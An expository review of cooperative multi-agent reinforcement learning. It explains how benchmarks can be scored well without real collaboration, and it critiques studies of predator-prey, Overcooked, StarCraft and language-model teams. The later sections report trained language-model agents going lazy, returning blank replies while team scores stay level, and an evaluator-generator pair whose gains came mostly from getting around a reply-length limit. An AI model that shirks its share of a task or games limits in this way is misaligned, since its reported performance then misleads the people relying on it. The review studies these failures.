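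This makes joint catches more frequent, but exploring predators also make more attempts alone. The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much exploration is needed. At a penalty of 2, trying looks better than holding back only if the partner tries more than one time in seven. If every exploratory move were an attempt to catch, a partner that explored 20% of the time would be enough, but one that explored 5% of the time would not. The method should therefore help most early in training, when agents explore a lot.

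Zhang and colleagues report that their method learned faster and reached higher final returns than ordinary VDN and QMIX in matrix games, predator-prey and StarCraft. They also report that weighted QMIX slowed early learning in their experiments. Their method avoids checking every combination of teammates' actions, so it should need less computation than Pareto actor-critic in large teams. A record of best results could mislead agents when rewards depend on luck, because one lucky outcome might keep a poor action looking good.

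Tao and colleagues instead work toward the best joint action over several rounds. In each round, they measure how much better every joint action is than the one chosen in the previous round, and count anything worse as zero. Suppose the first round of the three-action game settles on an outcome worth 0. In the next round, the −12s become 0 and only the joint choice of A has a positive value, 8. QMIX can represent that table exactly, and even VDN would choose correctly.

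Clipping away bad outcomes addresses a weakness that Tao and colleagues find in earlier methods. QPLEX can settle permanently on several inferior joint actions. ResQ, which adds a correction to a QMIX-like value, can lose the best joint action after finding it. Tao and colleagues report that existing methods perform poorly in their one-step games and predator-prey tests, and that their own method does better. But clipping only helps if the joint value is accurate, which requires the agents to have tried the good action.

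### Which versions of the task are solved

Researchers have changed the capture rule as well as the learning method, so results from tasks with the same name can mean different things:

| Version | Who must act together | Penalty as a share of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Two of four predators | 50% to 150% | VDN and QMIX flee at 100% and above; the stricter QTRAN keeps learning |
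| Böhmer and colleagues | Two of eight predators | 0% to 20% | VDN fails at 15%; DCG succeeds at 20% |
| Christianos and colleagues, foraging | Two agents | 60% | Only Pareto actor-critic and its variant do well |

VDN coped with a penalty of 50% in Son and colleagues' version of the task but failed at 15% in Böhmer and colleagues' version. The difference in catch rules is a likely reason. In the first version, predators catch a prey by having it within their field of view, so two predators that stay near the same prey will often catch it together. In the second, they must also choose the same special action at the same step.

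*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a still easier rule, which requires only that two predators be next to the prey for an attempt to succeed. A predator can see whether a partner is there, so it no longer has to guess what the partner is about to do. The paper's method learns which agents should influence each other, and it did best in the paper's tests. Teams that fail at this task typically crowd into a corner of the grid.

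*Multi-Agent Synchronization Tasks* (Fernandez, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) tested the same method, along with DCG and another graph-based method, under the stricter rule of simultaneous catches. Predators gained 10 points for a catch and lost 2 for a failed attempt. Over ten training runs per condition, DCG did well when two predators had to choose the same catch action, but only moderately well when they had to choose different ones. None of the three methods did well when a catch required three predators.

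DCG's difficulty with three predators has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose one or two attempts lose *p* points and three gain 10. Payoffs for pairs can match the results for zero, one and two attempts, but any such set of payoffs gives three attempts a value of

$$3(-p)-3(-p)+0=0$$

The payoffs therefore can't represent the reward for the triple catch without getting other values wrong. VDN has the same problem with pairs. Böhmer and colleagues note that payoffs for larger groups would remove this limit but would take more experience to learn.

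Several methods solve the two-predator version with a penalty of 2, but the results don't extend to every penalty, capture rule or team size. All of these methods need the agents to find a successful joint action by chance at some point. Such successes become too rare with many agents, so Christianos and colleagues restricted their tests with many agents to tasks without this kind of risk.

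## Cooperative benchmarks that can be scored without mutual help

In Böhmer and colleagues' capture task, predators that never attempt a joint catch score zero, so their failure is obvious. Many benchmarks for cooperative learning have no such rule, so a team can do well in a simulated kitchen, a task-allocation game or a StarCraft battle even if its members help each other very little.

### Handing over an onion

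In Overcooked, a video game that researchers adapted to test cooperation, two cooks work in a small kitchen. To serve a soup, they have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a serving station. The cooks share the reward. Neither cook can finish a soup alone in some kitchens, but in others one cook can do everything while the partner stands still.

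Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count how often one cook's action sets up what the other's action needs. They describe every action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the facts it makes true. An action by cook *j* at time *t* and one by cook *i* some *k* steps later are *interdependent* if

$$\text{effects}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq\text{preconditions}(a_i^{\,t+k}),\qquad i\neq j$$

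Suppose one cook (the giver) puts an onion on the counter. The onion being there is the effect of that action and the precondition for the other cook (the receiver) to pick it up. The interdependence is *constructive*, essentially a useful handover, if the onion ends up in a served soup and the cooks weren't just passing it back and forth.

The count comes directly from the rules of the game, so it doesn't need a statistical test such as CCM. But it misses coordination that involves no handover, so two cooks who each take one pot and stay out of each other's way would score zero.

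### Reward beside interdependence

Biswas and colleagues tested four methods for training agents to work with partners they did not train with. Each method (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) produces a varied population of partners, then trains one agent with partners drawn from it. The researchers paired the resulting agents with copies of themselves, models of human players and, in the final user study, 31 people.

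| Agent and partner | Reward, help optional | Constructive interdependences | Reward, help required | Constructive interdependences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE with its copy | 120 | 10.23 | 200 | 30.43 |
| MEP with its copy | 100 | 1.05 | 140 | 29.5 |
| HSP with its copy | 120 | 1.82 | 100 | 22.87 |
| FCP with its copy | 60 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 |
| COLE with people | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP with people | 50 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
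| HSP with people | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| FCP with people | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

Where help was optional, COLE and HSP each earned a reward of 120 when paired with a copy of themselves, but the COLE pair had more than five times as many constructive interdependences. When paired with the human models, HSP earned 160 with 4.5 constructive interdependences, while COLE earned 100 with 7.52. In the study with people, the correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where help was required but only 0.19 where it was optional.

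The high correlation is almost guaranteed because every soup in the required kitchen needs the same number of handovers. A soup takes three onions and a dish, so a cook who can reach only those supplies has to hand over four items. If a soup earns 20 points, as in the standard version of the game, the teams with people made between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive handovers per soup in that kitchen, so counting handovers is nearly the same as counting soups. In the optional kitchen, the same calculation gives between 0.4 and 0.9 per soup.

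In the optional kitchen, the agents also failed to act on 70% to 98% of their human partners' openings for cooperation, compared with 37% to 41% in the required one. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as the agents rejecting attempts to cooperate. However, they count putting an onion on the counter as an opening because a partner could pick it up, and some people may have put one down only to free their hands.

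It is less clear whether the missing handovers would have raised the score. Biswas and colleagues describe passing onions over the middle counter as more efficient than working separately, but HSP's pair matched COLE's score with few handovers. In a preliminary experiment, they added a bonus of 0.3 for each constructive interdependence to the training reward of FCP, MEP and HSP. Interdependence rose and the task reward stayed about the same. The researchers present this as a success because the agents learned to cooperate without losing task reward. But the extra handovers didn't improve the team's result, so they were not collaboration in that kitchen. They might become useful with a partner who relies on them, but we can't tell that from the training curves.

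### Equal returns and unequal interference

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compares teams by their interference, completion of shared tasks, division of labour and wasted effort, as well as by their return. Most of these comparisons use a testbed called STAT, where three to nine agents divide between 6 and 100 tasks on a grid among themselves. A free agent picks a task, travels to it and carries it out. When several agents pick the same task at the same step, the nearest one keeps it and the others idle for that step.

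Suppose five agents are free, and three pick task A while two pick task B. These choices cause two conflicts and force three agents to idle, so the team starts two tasks. If all five had picked different tasks, the team would have started five tasks, with no conflicts or forced idling.

The researchers compared pairs of methods across nine settings of grid size, team size and number of tasks. In 121 of the 276 comparisons, the two teams' average returns differed by at most 1%. In 38 of these 121, one team had at least twice as much forced idling as the other, and in 31, one team had at least twice as many conflicts. In nine cases, the gap in one or both measures was at least fivefold.

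These ratios can make small differences look large. At each decision, every free agent either keeps a task or idles. If five free agents keep an average of 4.9 tasks in one team and 4.8 in another, the average number forced to idle doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, while the number of tasks started falls by only 2%. This helps explain why Cardei and colleagues found smaller differences in how widely the agents spread out and how quickly they finished tasks.

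A further experiment suggests that conflicts reduce these teams' returns only slightly. The researchers retrained three methods with a penalty for every agent that lost a conflict, using five agents and 12 tasks. Conflicts fell by 22.4% for FDQN (a factorized deep Q-network), 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learners, but the return, excluding the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for all three. An agent that loses a conflict loses one step, which matters little when travel and work take many steps. The same number of conflicts would matter more in a task where the losing agent took longer to find other work.

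Cardei and colleagues also examined two established benchmarks. In a foraging task with two agents that saw the whole grid, MAPPO earned a return of 0.984 and independent Q-learners earned 0.994. Despite the nearly equal returns, the Q-learners had 65% fewer failed attempts to load food and collected it 16% faster.

Low interference isn't always a good sign, because robots that hardly work rarely get in each other's way. In a four-robot warehouse simulation, robots trained with MAPPO blocked each other's movements about 14 times less often than robots trained with independent PPO, but they made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.71.

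### StarCraft battles won from a timetable

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, introduced a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit. Its stated aim was to evaluate how well independent agents learn to coordinate. SMAC became one of the most popular multi-agent benchmarks, and by 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle on most of its maps.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much these teams needed to see. They trained agents that observed only their own identity and the current time step, and nothing about enemies or teammates. Once trained, such an agent has the same chances of moving left or firing at step 12 whatever is happening around it. With MAPPO, these agents did as well as agents with full observations on several maps, including battles of five units against five and eight against eight. On some harder maps they did worse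 but still won often. They failed with both MAPPO and QMIX on only four maps.

A timetable can work because the original maps fix the starting positions and types of units. The enemy is also more predictable than researchers had assumed. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that the difficulty setting of StarCraft's built-in AI did not affect the enemy's behaviour in a test on three maps. With the same random seed, the rewards of randomly acting agents agreed across difficulty settings to at least the tenth decimal place. The enemy units apparently follow a single order from the map file to advance to a point and attack whatever they meet.

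The winning teams may still have worked together. Five units following a timetable can fire at the same enemy at the same moment, which is a useful joint action. The agents learned that plan together, through a centralized training method that used information about the whole battlefield, but they could not respond to one another during the battle. A high win rate on these maps is therefore weak evidence that agents can notice what a teammate needs and react to it.

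### What later benchmarks changed

SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement benchmark, randomizes unit types and starting positions in every battle and varies sight and attack ranges between units. The timetable policy failed to learn a good strategy on any SMACv2 map. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles between teams of equal size, but very few when they had 20 units against 23.

Agents that have to observe the battlefield don't necessarily collaborate, since they might react to enemies and ignore their teammates. Ellis and colleagues showed that hiding information about teammates made it harder to predict the values QMIX had learned. This is only indirect evidence of collaboration, because a team's chances of winning depend on how many of its members are alive even if no agent adjusts its actions to the others.

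They therefore added a harder variant in which the first unit to spot an enemy can see it normally, while its teammates may never see it even at close range. To choose targets together, the units must convey information through their behaviour. At the strictest setting, QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach even modest win rates with six units against five. With normal sight, both algorithms came close to solving some of the same maps.

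Other researchers changed the opponent. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SMAC-HARD, which varies the enemy's scripts and adds black-box tests. The paper also proposes its own test, which keeps the battle the same but varies several aspects of the enemy's behaviour. These changes penalize a team that has memorized one enemy, but don't by themselves require teammates to help each other.

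Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents in the original Overcooked cooking game fail with new partners largely because those partners lead them into situations the agents never encountered in training. The researchers built a new version, *OvercookedV2*, in which agents need more than familiarity with every situation to coordinate well.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested whether such redesigns changed what agents learn. They trained agents with MAPPO and independent PPO on 37 scenarios and measured whether one agent's observations and history help predict a teammate's action better than the teammate's own observations and history do alone. They did in one of five layouts of the original Overcooked and in nine of 11 in the new version. For StarCraft-style battles, they did on six of nine old maps and two of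 three new ones, or 67% of each. With only three new maps, the equal percentages are weak evidence of the redesign's effect. Memory improved performance in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, although researchers usually present these tasks as requiring agents to infer what they can't see.

The audit's positive results are weaker evidence than its negative ones. Tessera and colleagues count a dependence as present if its measured value exceeds the average obtained after shuffling each agent's actions. Noise alone would pass this threshold about half the time. They also take the highest value across several agents and training set-ups, which makes a chance result even more likely. They describe the measures as diagnostic tools, not strict tests.

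### When agents that never met seem to influence each other

Shuffling can fail much more badly when the agents are still learning. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) paired agents from separate training runs, so neither could have affected the other. A standard test still indicated influence in all 2,000 pairs from one game and 1,999 of 2,000 from another.

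The test uses *transfer entropy*, which measures how much agent *Y*'s current action helps predict agent *X*'s next one when *X*'s current action is already known:

$$T_{Y\to X}=I(X_{t+1};\,Y_t\mid X_t)$$

Here *I* is mutual information. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled *Y*'s actions over the whole run 200 times and recalculated the measure each time. They counted the influence as real if at most nine of the shuffled values were at least as high as the original.

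The test goes wrong because both agents change during training. Suppose two unconnected agents, *X* and *Y*, each contribute to a common fund in 50% of early rounds and 10% of later ones, with as many early rounds as later ones. Over the whole run, *X* contributes 43% of the time when *Y* does and 24% of the time when *Y* doesn't, because a contribution by *Y* suggests that the round is an early one. Shuffling *Y*'s actions over the whole run removes this correlation and makes both figures 30%. The original data then look significant, although the correlation comes only from the stage of training.

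In the experiments, much of the change came from exploration. At first the agents always chose at random, but after about 7,800 of the 12,000 rounds they did so only 2% of the time. Giving each agent its own exploration schedule didn't help, because the test requires only that both agents change, not that they change in step. Even with exploration held constant, the test reported false influence in 23.5% of pairs of table-based Q-learners and 44% of pairs of deep Q-networks.

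Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies. The first drops the first 8,000 rounds. The second shuffles actions only within each of 32 short blocks of training, which in the example would keep the 43% and 24% figures in the shuffled data. The third also shuffles within blocks, but makes the measure account for the stage of training as well. A sound test should report false influence in about 5% of pairs.

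| Remedy | Common fund, one learner | Common fund, four learners | Coordination race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Account for training stage | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

No remedy worked in all three cases. The researchers recommend shuffling within blocks, although this can miss real influence that builds up slowly. When such influence was present, shuffling within blocks detected it in 43% of pairs, compared with 57.5% for dropping the early rounds.

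Barton et al. and Atif et al. avoided this problem by switching learning off before they measured their predators, and Tessera et al. did so by measuring policies after training. But behaviour can also follow a pattern within each episode. Two StarCraft units that both advance for ten steps and then fire will seem linked even if each follows its own schedule. Shuffling their actions within the battle destroys that pattern, so the shuffled baseline can't correct for it. Measures that account for each agent's observations may remove part of this effect. A direct check would pair one unit's record with a teammate's record from a different battle, because any dependence that remains can't come from the two responding to each other.

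### When the reward is enough

Solving the task is arguably enough if the team will keep the same members, task and opponents, and if the reward includes everything its users care about. For example, two cooks who already serve as many soups as possible by working separately have no reason to start passing onions. Cardei and colleagues' teams gained almost nothing from having fewer conflicts, so an operator who cared only about finished tasks could ignore the conflicts.

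The argument fails when an agent gets a new partner. Biswas and colleagues paired their agents with a scripted cook that helps by putting onions on the counter for its partner to pick up and cook. COLE and HSP had both earned a reward of 120 in training conditions, paired with copies of themselves, but with the scripted cook COLE earned 36 and HSP earned 0. MEP's reward fell from 100 to 43 and FCP's from 60 to 0.

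Unused onions don't fully explain the zeros. FCP had served soups with its copy without any constructive handovers, so it should have been able to serve some here by ignoring its partner. The scripted cook may have got in its way or, as Gessler and colleagues' findings would suggest, the onions on the counter may have put it in a situation it had never met. Frequent handovers with a copy didn't guarantee success either, since COLE had far more of them than MEP but lost a larger share of its reward. Partners that train together can develop habits that work only between themselves. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) argues that when agents succeed easily through such habits, researchers should re-examine the benchmark before blaming the algorithm.

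The reward score with the scripted cook was enough to expose the problem, and testing agents under the conditions they will face is better than guessing from their behaviour in training. But nobody can test every possible partner, and a measure of how agents work together can help researchers decide which changes to test.

A team's score doesn't predict how well it will do after losing a teammate. Imagine three pairs of cooks that each earn 120 points in a kitchen where help is optional. In the first pair, each cook works alone and earns 60. In the second, one cook fetches ingredients and the other cooks, and neither has learned the other's job. In the third, one cook does everything while the other stands idle and has learned nothing. If a cook drops out, the first pair still earns 60 and the second earns nothing. The third earns either 120 or nothing, depending on who leaves. The second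 pair collaborates most but is the most fragile here, so more collaboration is not always better.

A high score on one task also doesn't guarantee a good score on a harder version. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) trained teams on a StarCraft battle with five units a side, then tested them with eight a side without further training. Two variants of the paper's method won every battle on the training map and none on the larger one. The full method, which gives the agents a structured source of randomness, won 83% on the training map and about 50% on the larger one. Of these three teams, the two with the best training scores therefore did worst on the larger map. The test covers only one pair of maps, and the paper doesn't measure how the units worked together. MAPPO and QMIX also won every training battle, but their networks have a fixed set of actions and could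 not play the larger one. Ellis and colleagues' timetable policies had matched agents with full observations on several maps, including this training map.

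## Language-model teams in which one agent does most of the work

A team of language models can score well even when one member does nothing. Developers build such teams to solve problems in mathematics, coding and research, for example by having one model plan and another calculate. The team's score is usually the share of problems it gets right, which doesn't show how much each model contributed.

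*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can leave one of two agents contributing little. The paper studied ReMA, an earlier system for solving maths problems. Its *meta-thinking agent* breaks a problem into steps and monitors progress, and its *reasoning agent* carries out the steps. The agents take turns writing, and each sees everything written so far. Both use the same neural network with different instructions, so training changes a single set of weights.

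### How one reward trains two agents

ReMA uses a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns a reward *R* for its final answer, its *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all the attempts at that problem. Training makes every turn of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

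Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the team gets two of eight attempts right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If the reasoning agent wrote nothing in one of the right attempts, its blank reply also gets an advantage of 1.73.

### A partner that returned blanks

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent accounted for the two Ls but not the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank, then gave 2,520 as the final answer instead of the correct 1,260. In a team trained with the researchers' remedy, the meta-thinking agent produced only a question about which letters repeat, and the reasoning agent identified both pairs and solved the problem.

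To measure laziness, the researchers block the model's attention to everything written in one turn and see how much its predictions for the next turn change. A small change means the turn had little influence. Like state-space perturbation of a predator's inputs, this measures dependence, not benefit. A wrong calculation that the partner copies has a large influence, while a careful check that confirms the partner's work may have very little.

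Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training with ReMA, the reasoning agent had much less than the meta-thinking agent. In one run, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The team's score on MATH500 only fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three of the 500 problems, so nobody could have inferred from the score that one agent had lost nearly all its influence.

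### Does training favour short conversations?

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training objective, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, *T*. Suppose a short attempt and a long one continue from the same point and earn the same reward. If *Z* is the size of a turn's update before this division and *g* its size afterwards, then

$$\frac{g_{\text{short}}}{g_{\text{long}}}=\frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}}\cdot\frac{Z_{\text{short}}}{Z_{\text{long}}}$$

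If the *Z*s are equal, a turn in a two-turn attempt counts twice as much as one in a four-turn attempt. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns, so the researchers conclude that dividing by the number of turns rewards laziness.

This argument has a gap. The researchers write that a short wrong attempt is penalized less than a long one, but their formula penalizes it more. Suppose lazy attempts take two turns, diligent ones take four, and both are right half the time. Right attempts have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, so the updates for lazy turns cancel out on average, as do those for diligent turns.

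The division therefore strengthens whatever training teaches about short attempts, whether that is to favour or avoid them. It encourages laziness only if lazy attempts do better than average, which could happen if the reasoning agent's contributions often introduce mistakes. Sunehag and colleagues explained the original lazy agents in the same way.

### Rewarding turns that the next turn depends on

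The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds a small bonus for influence. To measure a turn's influence, the researchers hide it and calculate how much less likely the next turn becomes. Training produces only one continuation of each turn, so they average this value over turns with nearly the same meaning in other attempts. The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reward turns for having less influence on the next one, but this is presumably a mistake.

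More discussion also gives the reasoning agent more chances to get stuck on an early mistake, so Dr. MAMR lets the agent discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

The researchers compared teams with a single agent trained by GRPO. These are average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

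| Model size (parameters) | Trained single agent | Untrained team | Team trained with ReMA | Team trained with Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

ReMA training improved the average score at every size, but the team still did worse than one trained agent. A developer who compared the team only with its untrained version would have called the training a success.

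Dr. MAMR teams did better than the single agent, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. At the largest size, more than half of the lead comes from two small benchmarks, where the lead is six questions in total.

The researchers also tested the 7-billion-parameter team on four benchmarks with parts of the remedy removed. The full version averaged 50.0%, compared with 46.2% for the single agent. Without restarts, the team averaged 47.2%, losing most of its lead. It averaged 43.6% without the influence bonus and 45.0% with the division by turns restored. To teach restarts, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples prepared with GPT-4o. They describe no such step for the single agent, so some of the team's lead may come from this extra training.

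### How language agents differ from predators

The reasoning agent resembles a lazy agent in a pursuit team, not a free rider, since it loses nothing by working.

But language agents take turns, so the reasoning agent can read its partner's plan before it replies. Predators move at the same time, so one attempting a joint capture has to guess what its partner is about to do. However, an empty turn leaves the next language agent with less to work from.

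Language agents also start with skills from pretraining. The reasoning agent was contributing before the training began, whereas a lazy predator may never have learned to hunt. Researchers can also give language agents instructions, which they can't do with a predator's network. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to give trivial replies, the gap in influence narrowed and the MATH500 score was 75.6%.

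When agents communicate in plain language, some laziness is easy to see, such as a blank reply. A fluent reply that only restates the partner's plan is harder to spot because it looks like work. Hiding the reply and letting the team continue is a better test of whether it helped than reading it.

### Partners that learn together

An agent may also fail to collaborate because it trained with an unresponsive partner. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to collaborate or act independently. Acting independently gives a higher reward at first, but after enough collaborative moves both agents get the full reward.

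In a two-turn version, the partner collaborates with a fixed probability π. The paper's rule is that the agent should collaborate if

$$(R_{\text{syn}}-R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi\ \ge\ R_{\text{ind}}-R_{\text{col}}$$

where the three rewards are for successful collaboration, acting independently and a collaborative move that has not yet paid off. If they are 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the partner must collaborate at least 75% of the time. With a partner that does so 70% of the time, the agent does best alone. Yet two agents that collaborated from the start would earn 1.3 each over the two turns, compared with 1.2 for acting independently.

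The rule fits a game in which both agents have to contribute, but the paper sets the threshold at one collaborative move. With that threshold, the rule should use 1 − π in place of π, and a more helpful partner would make an agent more tempted to leave the work to that partner.

In games of 10 and 20 turns, the best policy against partners that collaborated at a fixed rate of 50%, 60% or 70% tended to avoid collaboration. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. The fixed-rate partners ignored what the agent did, so helping them never made them more helpful. The agent might have learned to collaborate with a partner that followed a fixed rule but responded to help.

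For a test on real tasks, Park and colleagues trained Phi-3, a small language model, in debates between two agents. The agents answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over two more turns. A separate model, the verifier, estimates whether each answer is right. An agent's reward combines the verifier's score for its own answer with the scores of both agents' later answers.

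The researchers tested teams of three that chose an answer by majority vote. One team was trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, then tested on school maths problems. Its score rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third, while an untrained team's score fell from 67.7% to 64.0%.

Trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1% on school maths problems when they answered without a debate, about the same as the original model's 60.9%. The training therefore improved how the agents used earlier answers, not their ability to solve a problem on the first try. This improvement could be collaboration or just a better habit of revising. Giving a trained agent only its own earlier answers would help distinguish the two.

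Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 debates, but its accuracy in the third turn fell by 11.4 points.

### Credit for helping later agents

When agents work in a fixed order, an early agent contributes partly by making the later ones more successful. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, define the credit of agent *k* as the change in the expected team reward when it acts:

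$$A_k=\mathbb E[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb E[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

Suppose a coding team passes 50% of its tests on average. Given the planner's outline, the average rises to 70%, so the planner's credit is 0.2. Given the coder's program as well, it falls to 60%, so the coder's credit is −0.1. Like COMA, the method compares an action with its alternatives, but it also accounts for how later agents would respond to each one.

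COSAC estimates this credit in four steps:

1. Run the team many times and record each agent's choices and the team's reward.
2. Fit a regression that gives every choice a value, so that the values of the agents' choices add up to roughly the team's reward.
3. For each agent, sample what the later agents would do after its actual choice and after its alternatives, and score the results with the fitted values.
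4. Update the agents in order, from first to last.

The third step requires the agents to generate more text but does not require testing their work again. An agent that always returns a blank would get a credit of zero, so COSAC, like COMA, can do little to help a lazy agent that has stopped exploring.

In simulated decision games with ten agents, COSAC lost less reward during learning than shared credit did (0.102 compared with 0.125 on a normalized scale). With two agents, shared credit did slightly better. The version of COSAC that adds up separate values also has the same weakness as VDN. When the reward depended entirely on the combination of two choices, it lost more than shared credit did (0.144 compared with 0.104). Using values for pairs of choices reduced the loss to 0.084.

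The results with language models are less certain. In one test, four small models answered ten science questions in sequence and earned a reward for agreeing on the right answer. COSAC teams reached a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for teams with shared credit, with standard errors of about 0.04.

In the other test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked on ten programming tasks. Average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with shared credit, but the difference was statistically borderline (p = 0.051) and 81% of it came from a single task. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so COSAC's main benefit was faster learning. These rewards don't show whether the team needed all four agents.

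*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) studies a system in which a main agent sends subagents to do research, and it measures their contributions directly by having a judge rate their reports. When only the main agent was trained, 27.4% of the reports were helpful and the team answered 70.4% of questions correctly. When all the agents were trained on shared credit, only 21.2% of the reports were helpful, yet accuracy was slightly higher, at 71.0%. Shared credit seems to have made the subagents less useful without lowering the team's accuracy. Giving subagents credit according to the usefulness of their reports raised the share of helpful reports to 31.5% and accuracy to 73.5%.

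### One agent with the same computation

A team may beat a single agent just because it generates more text. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gives both the same number of model calls. Optimizing a team around a model with fixed weights raised the score by 0.112, compared with 0.097 for optimizing a single agent, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only matched the single agent.

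*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for single agents. Messages between agents are made from the information available to the team, so they can't contain more information about the answer than a single agent would have if it saw everything. An ideal single agent with all that information would therefore do at least as well as the team. But the argument doesn't establish which arrangement of real models will find the answer, because a model can have all the information it needs and still fail to work the answer out, as can happen with a maths problem.

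Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare how much experience teams and single agents need to learn a task. In their theory, teams have a clear advantage when the task splits into independent parts, where members have little need to respond to each other, and a smaller advantage when the parts depend on each other.

The most direct test of joint training comes from Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*. They trained three kinds of team on maths and coding problems:

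- An evaluator checks a generator's answer and can send it back for revision.
- Three generators answer separately, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- An orchestrator makes a plan, three workers propose solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Every team improved with training. As a baseline, the researchers trained one model alone and then put copies of it in every role of the same team. This resembles Yong and Miikkulainen's baseline of separately evolved predators. The copies did at least as well as the jointly trained teams of the second and third kinds. Only the evaluator and generator beat the copies, and only when each had its own trainable parameters. This pair lost its advantage on coding problems at the largest model size.

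The winning pair had learned to collaborate. Each maths reply could contain at most 5,120 tokens (words or pieces of words). The evaluator learned to send back answers that had hit this limit before they were finished, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn.

But the pair's advantage came mostly from getting around the length limit. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule of retrying every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting a single agent write one longer answer removed most of the pair's advantage.

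Zeng and colleagues trained each team only once and did not give the teams and the single agent equal total computation. The teams made several model calls per problem during training while the single agent made one, so equal computation would probably have made it harder for the teams to beat the single agent.
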